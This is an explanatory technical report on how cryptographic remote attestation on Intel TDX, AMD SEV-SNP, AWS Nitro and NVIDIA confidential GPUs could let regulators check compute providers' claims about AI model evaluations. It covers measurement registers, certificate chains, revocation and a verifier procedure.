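# Using cryptographic attestation to verify what a compute provider says about a workload

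## What compute providers claim, and why outsiders cannot simply check

A compute provider owns or operates the machines on which software runs. It may be a cloud company, a data-centre operator, or an AI developer with its own hardware. Customers, auditors and regulators often need to know what those machines did, but mostly they have only the provider's statement. Remote attestation is a way to get better evidence. The machine's processor records which software it loaded and signs the record with a key that the operator cannot reach, and a distant party checks the signature. Cloud customers already use it to confirm that their own software is running unaltered on somebody else's machine. Using it to give third parties evidence about AI workloads is newer and much less settled.

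For example, a provider might tell a regulator that on a given day its machine ran evaluation program E on model M with dataset D and obtained score S. E is a script that puts the questions in D to the model, grades the answers and adds up a score. S measures how much help the model gives with building a weapon. M belongs to the provider's customer, an AI developer, which may release M only if S is under a limit.

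The claim can be false in many ways, all of which could leave the same entry in the provider's log. The machine may have run an older and weaker version of M. Someone may have removed the questions that M answers best from D, changed how E grades, or run E ten times and reported only the lowest score. Or an employee may have typed the number without anyone running anything.

### Looking inside, and reading the logs

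Letting the regulator inspect M and D directly would risk exposing both. The weights of M (the numbers that make up the trained model) are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and D has to stay secret too, or developers could train their models on its questions. Even with a copy of M, the regulator would not know whether M was the model on the machine that day.

The provider may not know the details of a workload either. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers collect billing records, power draw, network traffic and, in some cases, figures on how busy each chip was. They do not normally have the code, the data or the training settings, because they design their services so that they cannot keep or inspect them. Their terms also allow them to access customer data only with permission, when legally compelled, or to keep the cluster working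 properly. An honest provider can therefore vouch that a customer had eight chips for six hours, but on E, M, D and S it is repeating what the customer said.

A dishonest provider can easily misreport a workload because it writes the logs. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close financial partners. This describes much of the industry. Google builds data centres for its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have close financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that sell access to a named model have a milder incentive to cheat their customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways they can do this, such as substituting a smaller model, storing the weights at lower precision, cutting the context short or trimming the reasoning budget. Each of these saves money, and a customer who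 sees only the text of the answers cannot detect it if it happens rarely enough. Song points out that a receipt signed by the company does not help, because the company is the party under suspicion.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order (revoked in January 2025) and the UK's voluntary testing arrangements, and found that all three relied on computing figures that companies report about themselves. None had set up an independent technical check that the figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed every relevant training run.

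### Five claims in one

The provider's sentence about E, M, D and S contains several claims, and providers usually make others alongside it. Some of these claims are harder than others to support with evidence from hardware.

The easiest claim to check is that the machine loaded an exact version of a program, E. A program is a file that must be loaded into memory before it can run, and the hardware or early boot code can compute its cryptographic hash as it loads.

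The model M and the data D are also files, but they usually arrive after the machine has started, from a disk or over the network. A fingerprint taken at start-up therefore misses them, unless E or another program already on record takes further fingerprints.

The result, S, is harder still to verify because it does not exist until E has finished. No record of what the machine loaded can contain it, so something trustworthy has to bind S to the program, the model and the data that produced it. Even a perfect binding would show only that E, given M and D, printed S. People would still have to read E to judge whether it is a good test of danger. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) similarly distinguishes the accuracy of a declared workload from its adherence to policy.

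The amount of computing a workload used also matters, because several rules apply only to models trained above a certain number of operations. This total builds up over many chips and hours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters on each chip that would count clock cycles or something similar, with the chip signing the readings. Without such meters, a provider can make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate. This estimate is mainly useful as a ceiling on any one job, because it includes everything the customer ran in those hours.

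The hardest claim to verify is that the provider ran nothing beyond the workloads it declared. No evidence about one job on one machine can support this claim. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) treats it as a separate problem from the correctness of the declared workloads.

This order holds for evidence from hardware. It is nearly reversed for someone working from the provider's business records, where the amount of computing is easy to establish but the program cannot be identified. But because those records are the provider's own, they help a provider check its customers far more than they help a regulator check the provider.

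### How the question entered AI governance

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote about the first of those two relationships. They proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries for the state, much as banks do in combating money laundering, and asked what a provider could find out about a customer's workload. They distinguished between compute accounting, which covers how much compute a customer uses; workload classification, which covers the kind of job, such as training or everyday use of a finished model; and detailed workload verification, which covers the specific code, model, data or evaluation.

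They thought accounting was feasible and classification probably was too. In one study they cited, classifiers using chip-level measurements distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. They cautioned against relying on this figure because researchers had mostly generated the test workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations, and because a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against a customer who is trying to fool them.

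Heim and colleagues judged that detailed verification, which the claim about E and M requires, was impossible at the time without directly seeing customer code and data. They wrote that protected areas inside modern processors might change that by letting a customer prove one fact about a workload without revealing anything else, but that these techniques had "yet to be fully validated and implemented in production contexts".

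Four months later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed the verification of compute workloads as an unsolved problem, including in the second relationship, where the provider has something to prove. A cloud company might want to show which models its customers had trained on its chips, as evidence that it was not hosting unreported large training runs. The paper suggested that a chip could return either a signature with the output of a computation, attesting that the computation ran as intended, or a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs, so that the owner could keep both private and later show that they match. Existing hardware lacked the firmware to do this, the firmware might need to be unusually secure, and the cost at the largest scale was another obstacle.

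The same paper contains a scheme close to the case of E and M. After studying a model inside protected hardware, an auditor has the hardware produce a certificate of exactly what it was running and puts that certificate in a public registry. A later user requests a certificate with each answer and compares it with the registered one. If anyone has changed the system since the audit, the certificates will differ. One difficulty Reuel and colleagues raise is that companies may change their models more often than auditors can audit them.

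Sources differ on how far things have moved since then. In April 2026, Ansari still classed workload attestation on AI chips as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype at the standard governance needs. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) was more hopeful about inference, the running of a finished model. It said that within two or three years, providers could meet a legal requirement to run inference inside protected hardware by adapting what they already have. It also noted that Google sells protected virtual machines but does not offer such protection for inference on Vertex AI, the service through which customers reach its Gemini models.

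These ratings conflict less than they seem to, because Ansari is concerned with training runs spread over hundreds or thousands of chips, and with states as adversaries. Running E on M is an easier case, since it is inference for a domestic regulator. Size is still an obstacle, though, because Gloria Z notes that the largest models do not fit into a single protected environment.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and protected hardware

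The fingerprints mentioned so far are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. Changing a single weight in M produces a completely different hash. A regulator can therefore use the hash to recognise M later without ever having had the weights. But the hash does not show what M can do, and comparing it is useful only to someone who knows which hash to expect.

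A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key sk secret and lets anyone have the linked public key pk. To sign a message m, the signer computes σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone can then compute Verify(pk, m, σ), which succeeds only if σ came from the holder of sk and m is unchanged. In the arrangement that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates the key pair and signs the measurements with the private key. The public key is distributed before any measurement starts.

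Without a chain of certificates, as Gloria Z remarks, a valid signature shows only that some key signed the hash. A provider could generate a key pair on a laptop, sign a false record and give the regulator the public key, and the signature would verify. Certificates let the regulator check whose key it is. Each one is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the key inside the chip. The regulator needs to hold only the public root key, and can verify each certificate in turn starting from it.

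The protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a program. If the hardware works as designed, the machine's operator cannot read or alter the program. Phones use TEEs to guard fingerprint data and cryptographic keys (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026), and cloud companies sell them as confidential computing. A whole virtual machine running inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine. The provider's control software still allots memory and disk to it, but can read only encrypted data there.

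This avoids both difficulties for the regulator. E, M and D stay inside, where neither the regulator nor the provider can read them, and a signed report comes out. The basic report records what the machine loaded, and Gloria Z warns that the presence of a program does not guarantee that it will run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* therefore somewhat overstates what remote attestation shows when it calls it a proof that the program is running as expected.

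The two main alternatives to attestation are re-running the computation and zero-knowledge proofs. To re-run the computation, the checker needs the weights, the inputs and the random seed. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its secrets, but in the most efficient full system known to Song, producing one takes about 71 to 93 times as long as a production server takes to process the prompt. Attestation adds far less overhead. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites overheads of 1.05 to 2.13 times for trusted execution environments (TEEs), though on small image-recognition models. However, attestation requires trusting the chip maker, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack.

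### Who does what in a check

The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023 as an informational document, outside its standards track. The RFC's vocabulary applies to any make of processor. The signed report is, in this case, what the RFC calls evidence.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
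|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The provider's machine, with its TEE |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Whoever publishes the hash of the approved version of E |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence against endorsements, reference values and a written policy, and issues a result | The regulator's own software, or a service it uses |
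| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

The provider, as a company, has no row. It made the claim and owns the machine, but the hardware produces the evidence, and the chip maker's endorsement is the reason to trust the signature. The chip maker endorses only the machine's ability to produce accurate evidence. It knows nothing about E, so someone else must supply the reference values.

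Birkholz and colleagues, however, allow one organisation to fill several of these roles. A regulator can be its own verifier, but a provider can also run the verifier or publish the reference values against which its own machine will be compared. For each role the provider takes on, the regulator is again relying on the provider's word for that part of the check.

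## How the hardware records and signs what was loaded

From the moment the machine powers on, each piece of software is hashed before it runs, and the hash is added to a protected record. Software inside the TEE then requests a report, attaches a little data of its own, and gets back a copy of the whole record signed by a key in the hardware.

Intel's and AMD's reports cover the processor's microcode and security firmware, and the confidential virtual machine where E runs. They omit the provider's operating system and hypervisor (the software that creates and manages virtual machines), which sit between those layers, because a TEE is meant to work without trusting either.

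### Extending a register

A measurement register is a small protected store that holds one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into it. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new component together:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

The sign ‖ means the two strings are joined end to end. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records how a computer started up, uses the same rule. Intel designed its run-time registers to resemble the TPM's (Intel, 2025). Intel's registers use the hash function SHA-384, which produces 384-bit values.

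Suppose a machine boots in three stages: firmware F, kernel K (the core of the operating system) and the evaluation program E. The register starts at zero. The hashes below are invented and four digits long, with H(F) = a1f0, H(K) = 5c3e and H(E) = 77b2. The table compares three boots: an honest one, one in which the provider has altered the kernel (hash c94d), and one in which the right components load in the wrong order.

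| Register | Honest boot | Altered kernel | K and E swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| After stage 1 | H(0000 ‖ a1f0) = 3d94 | H(0000 ‖ a1f0) = 3d94 | H(0000 ‖ a1f0) = 3d94 |
| After stage 2 | H(3d94 ‖ 5c3e) = e807 | H(3d94 ‖ c94d) = 1b6a | H(3d94 ‖ 77b2) = 60fc |
| After stage 3 | H(e807 ‖ 77b2) = 42d5 | H(1b6a ‖ 77b2) = f318 | H(60fc ‖ 5c3e) = 9ae1 |

With the altered kernel, E is unchanged, but its hash is combined with 1b6a instead of e807, so the final value also differs. To hide the change, the provider would need a string x for which H(1b6a ‖ x) = 42d5. A computer would find one after some tens of thousands of tries with four-digit hashes, but the search is hopeless with SHA-384.

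The scheme also depends on hashing each component before it runs. An altered kernel cannot remove its own hash, because the firmware recorded it first. But it can falsify everything that follows, for example by extending the register with H(E) and then running a different program. A verifier who does not recognise the kernel therefore has no reason to believe any later entry. For the same reason, something the provider cannot change must measure the first stage.

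Nobody can recover F, K or E from the value 42d5, so the machine normally keeps a log of the hashes used to compute it. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log. The log doesn't need its own signature, because a false log would produce a different final value.

### Intel TDX

On Intel machines, the TDX module does the first measuring. Christer and Rezabek, in *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, describe it as an Intel-signed program that stands between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines. Every report includes the module's own hash and security version. Because a provider can update the module while virtual machines are running, the report gives both the version at the time the virtual machine was created and the current version.

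The provider's hypervisor sends commands to the module to build the virtual machine page by page, and the module keeps a running SHA-384 digest of the build. Each command that adds a page also adds the page's address to the digest. A separate command adds the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. A final command closes the digest, and later attempts to add to it fail. The result is the launch measurement, MRTD.

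The provider assembles the virtual machine but does not control what the module records about the assembly. The provider may leave a page's contents out of the digest, which is legitimate for memory that the virtual machine will wipe before use, but MRTD then differs from the value for a build that included those contents.

MRTD typically covers the virtual firmware and the initial configuration. Software that loads later goes into four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which start at zero and which software inside the virtual machine extends. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out what each usually holds:

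- RTMR0 holds firmware data, such as the firmware's configuration.
- RTMR1 holds operating-system code, such as the kernel.
- RTMR2 holds the boot settings, including the kernel's command line and the initial disk, a small file system that the kernel unpacks into memory in order to start.
- RTMR3 is available for applications and monitoring tools that run after the boot.

If the developer packs E into the initial disk, its hash contributes to RTMR2. RTMR3 is the natural place to record the model and the data. E could hash M and D as it opens them and extend the register with the results. The hardware doesn't force E to do this, so someone has to read E to find out whether it does.

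When E has finished, it can request a report from the module and pass in 64 bytes of its choice. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, this field typically holds a nonce. It has room for both a 256-bit nonce and a 256-bit hash, so E could also include a hash of the score S in the report.

Intel lists MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG among the values that the provider's hypervisor sets when it creates the virtual machine. They are not measurements, although they look like them and appear beside MRTD in the report. If the provider wrote the hash of M into one of these fields, the signature would show only that the provider chose that value at launch. The value becomes useful if measured software inside the virtual machine compares it with the hash of the model it loads and stops when they differ.

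The processor protects the record that the module returns with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Only that processor can use the key, so a regulator elsewhere cannot check the record. The virtual machine therefore sends the record to the quoting enclave. This is a small program in SGX, an older kind of Intel TEE that isolates part of an application instead of a whole virtual machine. The enclave uses a processor instruction to check the code, then signs the contents to produce what Intel calls a quote.

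The quoting enclave typically generates its signing key at random when it first starts. Another enclave on the same machine certifies that key with a key that Intel has certified, so the regulator can trace the signing key back to Intel's root. The request for a quote passes through the provider's software, so the provider can block a report. If the provider alters a report on the way to the quoting enclave, the authentication code no longer matches.

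An SGX enclave is no longer the only way to produce a quote. Intel also describes a design in which a hardware security engine certifies a virtual machine that does the quoting. In another design, an extension of the TDX module handles quoting, but this was still a draft on Intel's documentation page in 2026. Xu (2026) posted Linux patches for such extensions in May, titled *Enable TDX Module Extensions and DICE-based TDX Quoting*, for initial review only.

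### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD uses one component, the AMD Secure Processor, for both recording and signing. This small dedicated processor is on the same chip and operates independently of the hypervisor. Its firmware measures the virtual machine, stores the result and signs the report.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out the steps. The hypervisor starts a launch, hands over the virtual machine's initial memory and then declares the launch finished. For each 4-kilobyte page the firmware updates a digest, which in slightly simplified form is

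new = SHA-384(old ‖ SHA-384(contents) ‖ type ‖ permissions ‖ address)

This is the extension rule with the page's position and access rights added, so moving a page changes the result just as editing it does. For some page types, including one that AMD calls "unmeasured", the firmware enters zeros instead of the contents hash. But the digest also covers the page type, so the provider cannot pass off an unmeasured page as an ordinary one.

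During the launch, the firmware can also place secret keys in the virtual machine's memory, encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot read them. The virtual machine and the secure processor use these keys to exchange encrypted, numbered messages through the hypervisor. Software in the virtual machine can use these messages to request a report at any time and, as on Intel, can include 64 bytes of its own data in the report. The secure processor signs the report without a quoting enclave.

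The chip can sign with either of two keys. It derives one of them, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from secrets unique to the chip and the security versions of its firmware and microcode. After an update, the chip can derive a new key. It can still derive the keys for older versions, and a provider may keep using one for a while so that customers have time to fetch the new certificate. The chip cannot derive a key for a version newer than the one installed, so a provider that has skipped a security fix cannot get a signature that belongs to the fixed version.

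The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) belongs to a cloud company instead of a chip. AMD keeps a secret seed for each enrolled company, derives the key material from it and encrypts that material for one machine. The company can then bar its virtual machines from using the VCEK. A VLEK signature shows that AMD provisioned the machine for that company, but the key does not identify the chip. The report has a separate field for the chip's identifier, but a setting can replace the identifier with zeros. Not being able to identify the chip matters little for a single run of E, but it matters a good deal to a regulator who is counting chips or needs to know whether two reports came from two machines.

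AMD's report identifies the secure processor's own firmware by version numbers but does not include a hash of it. Intel's report includes both for the TDX module. A regulator could not use AMD's report to check the firmware against published source code, and would have to trust that AMD signed the right firmware.

The provider may also be able to move a running virtual machine to other hardware. Intel and AMD both support this through a helper, a confidential virtual machine that manages the transfer and becomes part of the trusted computing base. Intel's report includes a hash covering any such helper, and AMD's includes the helper's report identifier. AMD advises verifiers to check the helper's own report as well.

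### Measured direct boot

AMD's launch measurement is often weak evidence that the machine loaded E. The report contains a single measurement of the virtual machine's software, which the firmware fixes at launch, and has no equivalent of Intel's run-time registers. At launch, the machine's memory usually contains only the virtual firmware, which then loads the kernel and everything else. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore judge the basic measurement insufficient to establish the integrity of the whole virtual machine. A provider could start the approved firmware, let it load a doctored kernel and E, and still obtain a genuine report with the measurement the regulator expects.

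Measured direct boot closes much of this gap. It consists of patches to QEMU, the provider-side program that runs virtual machines, and to OVMF, the virtual firmware. The patches reserve space in the firmware file for a table of hashes. Before launch, QEMU hashes the kernel, the initial disk and the command line and writes the results into the table. Because the table is part of the firmware image, the secure processor measures it along with the rest. When OVMF starts, it hashes the three components it received and compares the results with the table.

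The provider controls QEMU and can make it write anything into the table of hashes. If the provider fills the table with the approved hashes but supplies a doctored kernel, OVMF finds a mismatch. If it fills the table with the doctored kernel's hash instead, OVMF finds no mismatch, but the launch measurement changes and the regulator sees an unfamiliar value. The provider therefore cannot run a doctored kernel under the approved measurement, provided that OVMF itself is the approved version.

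The measurement covers E if E is in the initial disk. If E is on a larger disk that the kernel opens later, a component that has already been measured has to check that disk. Unchecked files are not recorded.

AMD processors can also support run-time registers, with extra software. SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, and the most privileged level can run a virtual TPM that is protected from the less privileged kernel. The kernel and later programs extend the virtual TPM's registers by the usual rule. The hardware's signature covers these registers only indirectly, through the measurement of the software that implements them, so the regulator has to trust that software too.

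### AWS Nitro

Amazon Web Services' Nitro Enclaves lets a customer split off an isolated virtual machine from a server it rents. The Nitro system hashes the enclave's image at startup. It keeps separate registers for the whole image, for the kernel with its boot files and for the application, so E can have its own value from the start. Software in the enclave can add a nonce, a public key and other data when it requests a report.

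The signature chains up to Amazon's root certificate, so Amazon is both the compute provider and what Birkholz and colleagues call the endorser. This may be acceptable to a customer who mainly fears a rogue administrator or a break-in. But a regulator checking what Amazon says about its own machines would have no signature from an independent chip maker to rely on.

### Adding the GPUs

A CPU's report contains no measurement of the GPUs, where a large model such as M does most of its computing. NVIDIA GPUs that support confidential computing therefore produce a second report, with evidence about their own firmware and configuration. Each GPU signs this evidence with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into it during manufacture and that software, firmware and the host system cannot read.

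NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how software inside the confidential virtual machine combines the two kinds of evidence. When the workload needs a secret, an attestation agent contacts an outside key server and gathers the GPU's report and the TDX or SEV-SNP measurements into one bundle for the verifier. If the bundle passes, the key server releases the key that decrypts the model.

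Two valid signatures do not show that the two chips were working together, since a provider might pair a CPU report from one machine with a GPU report from another. The verifier therefore relies on the agent, which collects the GPU's evidence from inside the virtual machine that the CPU has measured. For this to work, the agent must be part of the measured software. The agent could also put a hash of the GPU's evidence into the 64-byte field of the CPU's report, so that nobody could replace one half of the bundle unnoticed.

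The sequence also limits what the bundle can show. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the virtual machine receives the key to the model. A bundle produced then shows that the CPU and GPU were in an approved state to receive M. It contains a hash of M only if measured software has already computed one, for instance from the encrypted file. To get evidence about the finished run, including S, E or the agent must request another report afterwards.

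As of 2026, according to NVIDIA's documents, the standard mode of this protection covers one GPU per virtual machine on the older H100 and H200. A separate, generally available mode called Protected PCIe covers eight. It works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, according to NVIDIA's release notes, and the operator has to assign all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single virtual machine.

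The newer HGX B200 and B300 systems support up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists both for single-GPU and multi-GPU use, but lists the RTX Pro 6000 for single-GPU use only. In the software design this list belongs to, NVIDIA also requires the operator to set every GPU on a machine to confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine, so a provider using it cannot protect E's run on two GPUs of an eight-GPU machine and rent out the other six.

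The largest unit is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also describes its protection as rack-scale. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, reports that support for the previous generation of racks, Grace Blackwell, was announced only on 21 October 2026. That support takes a different form, "Confidential Bare Metal", in which the tenant must build and harden the host operating system and all the other software.

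Gloria Z's objection that the largest models do not fit into one protected environment is therefore weaker than it was when the limit was a single GPU. NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on a B300 system under TDX, and throughput was 1.0% to 7.5% lower than on the same system unprotected. These are NVIDIA's own figures for steady-state inference. A training run across thousands of GPUs would still need many separate bundles.

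These reports have no dedicated field for a model, dataset or score, so M, D and S appear in the table below only where software supplies them.

| Content | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro | NVIDIA GPU | Part of the example it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | MRTD | Launch measurement | Registers for image, kernel and application | Firmware measurements | Virtual firmware on TDX and SEV-SNP; E on Nitro, and on SEV-SNP if measured direct boot is in use and E is in the initial disk |
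| Software and files loaded later | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None without a virtual TPM | Further registers open to the enclave's software | – | E on TDX; M and D if measured software hashes them |
| Data supplied with the request | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Nonce, public key, other data | Nonce | S, and hashes of M and D, if E supplies them |
| Labels the provider sets at launch | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Host data | – | – | Only the provider's word, unless measured software checks the label |
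| Debugging and protection settings | Attributes | Guest policy, platform information | Registers read zero in debug mode | Confidential-computing mode | Whether the provider could have read or altered E, M and D during the run |
| Security versions | Processor and TDX module | Firmware and microcode | – | Driver and firmware | Whether known flaws could undermine the rest |
| Hardware identity | Machine's certificate | Chip identifier, unless blanked | Identifier of the enclave and its host | Device certificate | Which machine ran E |
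| Signing key | Quoting enclave's key, under Intel's root | VCEK or VLEK, under AMD's root | Key under Amazon's root | Key fused into the GPU, under NVIDIA's root | Which company the regulator has to trust for the record |

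## Checking a report against the chip maker's keys and a policy

A provider could have made up the report it sends, so the verifier first has to check that a genuine chip signed it, and that the chip had the fixes and settings without which its signature is worth little. Comparing the measurements is useful only after that. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* notes that any party can verify a report, anywhere, and chooses which checks to perform. Two verifiers can therefore reach different verdicts on the same report.

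### The procedure

Suppose the provider ran E in a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX, with one NVIDIA GPU attached. The regulator sent a 32-byte nonce beforehand. When E finished, it requested a report and filled the report's 64-byte field with the nonce, followed by a 32-byte hash of the results file containing S. The provider has sent this report, the GPU's report and the certificates as one bundle.

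```
appraise(bundle, nonce, policy):

  r = parse(bundle.cpu_report)

  chain = certificates linking r's signing key to policy.cpu_root
  if a link is missing or invalid:             reject "unknown signer"
  if chain includes a revoked certificate:     reject "revoked key"
  if the signature on r does not verify:       reject "bad signature"

  status = look up r's and chain's security versions
           in the chip maker's signed version data
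  if policy does not allow status:             reject "security version"
  if debug mode is on in r:                    reject "debug mode"
  if another setting in r breaks policy:       reject "settings"

  if first 32 bytes of r.caller_data ≠ nonce:  reject "wrong nonce"
  if r.measurements ≠ policy.reference_values: reject "unknown software"

  g = parse(bundle.gpu_report)
  repeat the chain, revocation, signature and nonce checks
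           on g, with policy.gpu_root
  if g.measurements ≠ NVIDIA's manifest:       reject "GPU firmware"

  return Sign(verifier_key, "accepted", policy.id, status,
              r.measurements, r.caller_data, time)
```

Until the verifier checks the signature, every field of the report is only an unverified claim by the provider. The verifier can still use those fields to choose which certificates to fetch, because the signature check will fail if the choice is wrong. The order of the later checks doesn't affect the verdict, since the report has to pass them all. But the verifier should record which check failed, because a provider can usually fix an outdated security version by installing an update, but needs to explain unknown software.

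### Tracing the signature to a root key

On Intel machines, the root key certifies one of two intermediate authorities, the Processor CA or the Platform CA. That authority certifies a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) for the machine. The PCK certifies the quoting enclave's key, which signs the report.

Because a program holds that last key, the verifier must also check that the program was Intel's quoting enclave. A different program with a certified key could sign anything. Intel publishes the enclave's identity, which consists of its signer, product number and permitted settings. The verifier compares these with the enclave's own report and then looks up the enclave's security version. In Intel's sample values, the permitted settings rule out a quoting enclave in debug mode.

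AMD's chain is shorter. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the AMD Root Key (ARK) certifies the AMD SEV Key (ASK), which certifies the VCEK that signs the report. Each processor generation generally has its own root, so a verifier needs the one that matches the chip.

AMD's server generates a VCEK certificate on request, using the chip's identifier and a set of firmware patch levels. An operator can request certificates for patch levels that its chip has not yet reached, so that they are ready before an update. This does not help a dishonest operator, because the chip still cannot derive the matching private key. However, the verifier must check that the patch levels in the certificate match those in the report. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes the certificate's values as essentially the verifier's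 reference values.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key Certificate Definition* names a separate SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK) in the certificate chain for the VLEK, the key that AMD issues to a cloud company. Eisoldt and colleagues instead place the VLEK under the ASK, like the VCEK, but AMD's own document is the better guide. Verification software has to handle reports signed with a VCEK and reports signed with a VLEK separately. For example, Debian's *verify.go*, a copy of code from Google's open-source verifier, has an error for a VLEK-signed report that arrives without a VLEK certificate.

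For the GPU, the verifier follows the device's certificates to NVIDIA's root in the same way.

The provider may supply any of the certificates except the root. If the verifier also took the root from the provider, the provider could forge the whole chain. Edgeless Systems avoids this by building AMD's root and intermediate certificates into the command-line tool for Contrast, its system for running confidential containers.

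### Revoked keys

A certificate chain can be valid even if someone has stolen the key at the end of it. Intel publishes lists of revoked PCK certificates for this case, which lets it withdraw trust from a single machine.

Intel updated these lists in November 2025, after researchers attacked SGX-based attestation in work known as TEE.fail. The researchers had built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel told verifiers to refresh their lists after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November and said the bot's attestations should then fail. The fakes still passed in the researchers' sample verification tool, which came with an older copy of the list.

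Intel sets its verification data, including the revocation lists, to expire 30 days after download, so a verifier that refreshes its copy only on expiry could accept a revoked key for most of a month. Intel also can't revoke a stolen key until it learns of the theft. The TEE.fail researchers published their work, but a provider that extracted a key from its own hardware would have a strong reason to hide it.

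AMD's list is less precise. It cannot single out one chip, because every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero and standard revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number. AMD could use the list to revoke an intermediate key, but this would affect a whole processor generation. A verifier that distrusts one chip can keep its own list of chip identifiers and check the identifier in each VCEK certificate against it.

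### Security versions and status labels

A genuine chip with a valid key may still be running firmware with a known vulnerability. Chip makers therefore give each security-critical component a security version number, which they increase when they fix a security flaw.

Intel's PCK certificate contains a code for the type of processor and 17 such numbers. The report itself contains more, covering the TDX module among other things. For each type of processor, Intel publishes a signed list of "TCB levels", with the newest first. Each level consists of a minimum for every component, a date and a status label. If x₁ … xₙ are the machine's numbers and L₁ … Lₙ are the minimums of level L, the rule is

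x meets L if xᵢ ≥ Lᵢ for every i

and the machine gets the label of the first level on the list that it meets. If it meets none, Intel does not support its configuration. For newer versions of the TDX module, the verifier also looks up the module on a separate list. A cautious policy goes by the worse of the two results.

One old component is enough to lower a machine's status. Intel's documentation includes sample data with two levels whose requirements differ only in the version of the enclave that certifies the quoting enclave's key. The UpToDate level, from November 2021, requires at least version 11, and the OutOfDate level, from January 2018, requires at least 5. A machine with version 10 fails the first level and meets the second, so its status is OutOfDate with a 2018 date, however new its other components are.

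Intel's *Platform TCB* defines six labels. The last column of the table suggests how a regulator might treat a report on E.

| Status | Intel's definition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Latest firmware and software, and no known advisories apply | Accept |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Latest patches, but a vulnerability remains that only software inside the TEE can mitigate | Accept if the approved image containing E has the mitigation |
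| ConfigurationNeeded | Latest patches, but the machine needs certain hardware settings to mitigate a vulnerability | Ask the provider to change the settings and run E again |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | Require both remedies |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks patches from the latest recovery | Depends on the policy's grace period |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks patches and also needs certain settings | As for OutOfDate, and require the settings |

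Verifiers differ on which labels they accept. One of Intel's sample policies accepts the first four. Oasis, a blockchain network that uses Intel TEEs, has code that accepts UpToDate and SWHardeningNeeded but groups ConfigurationNeeded with OutOfDate under an option whose name begins with "unsafe". A regulator would do better with Oasis's rule, because the provider controls the hardware settings and the regulator would otherwise have to trust that it had chosen them properly.

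AMD's certificates contain patch levels but no indication of whether they are acceptable, so the policy has to set a minimum for each component. Most of the processors that AMD's specification covers have four components with patch levels: the secure processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. The newer Turin generation adds a fifth. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the provider can use a command on the host to set the version that appears in reports. The provider can understate the version but not overstate it, so the actual version is at least as high as the reported one.

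### What happens when Intel fixes a flaw

Intel usually responds to a security flaw in these components by publishing a fix and a new TCB level, a process it calls TCB recovery. It aims to do this twice a year. Machines without the fix are then rated OutOfDate. Their signatures still verify and their certificates are not revoked, so a verifier that checked only the signature would not detect the missing fix.

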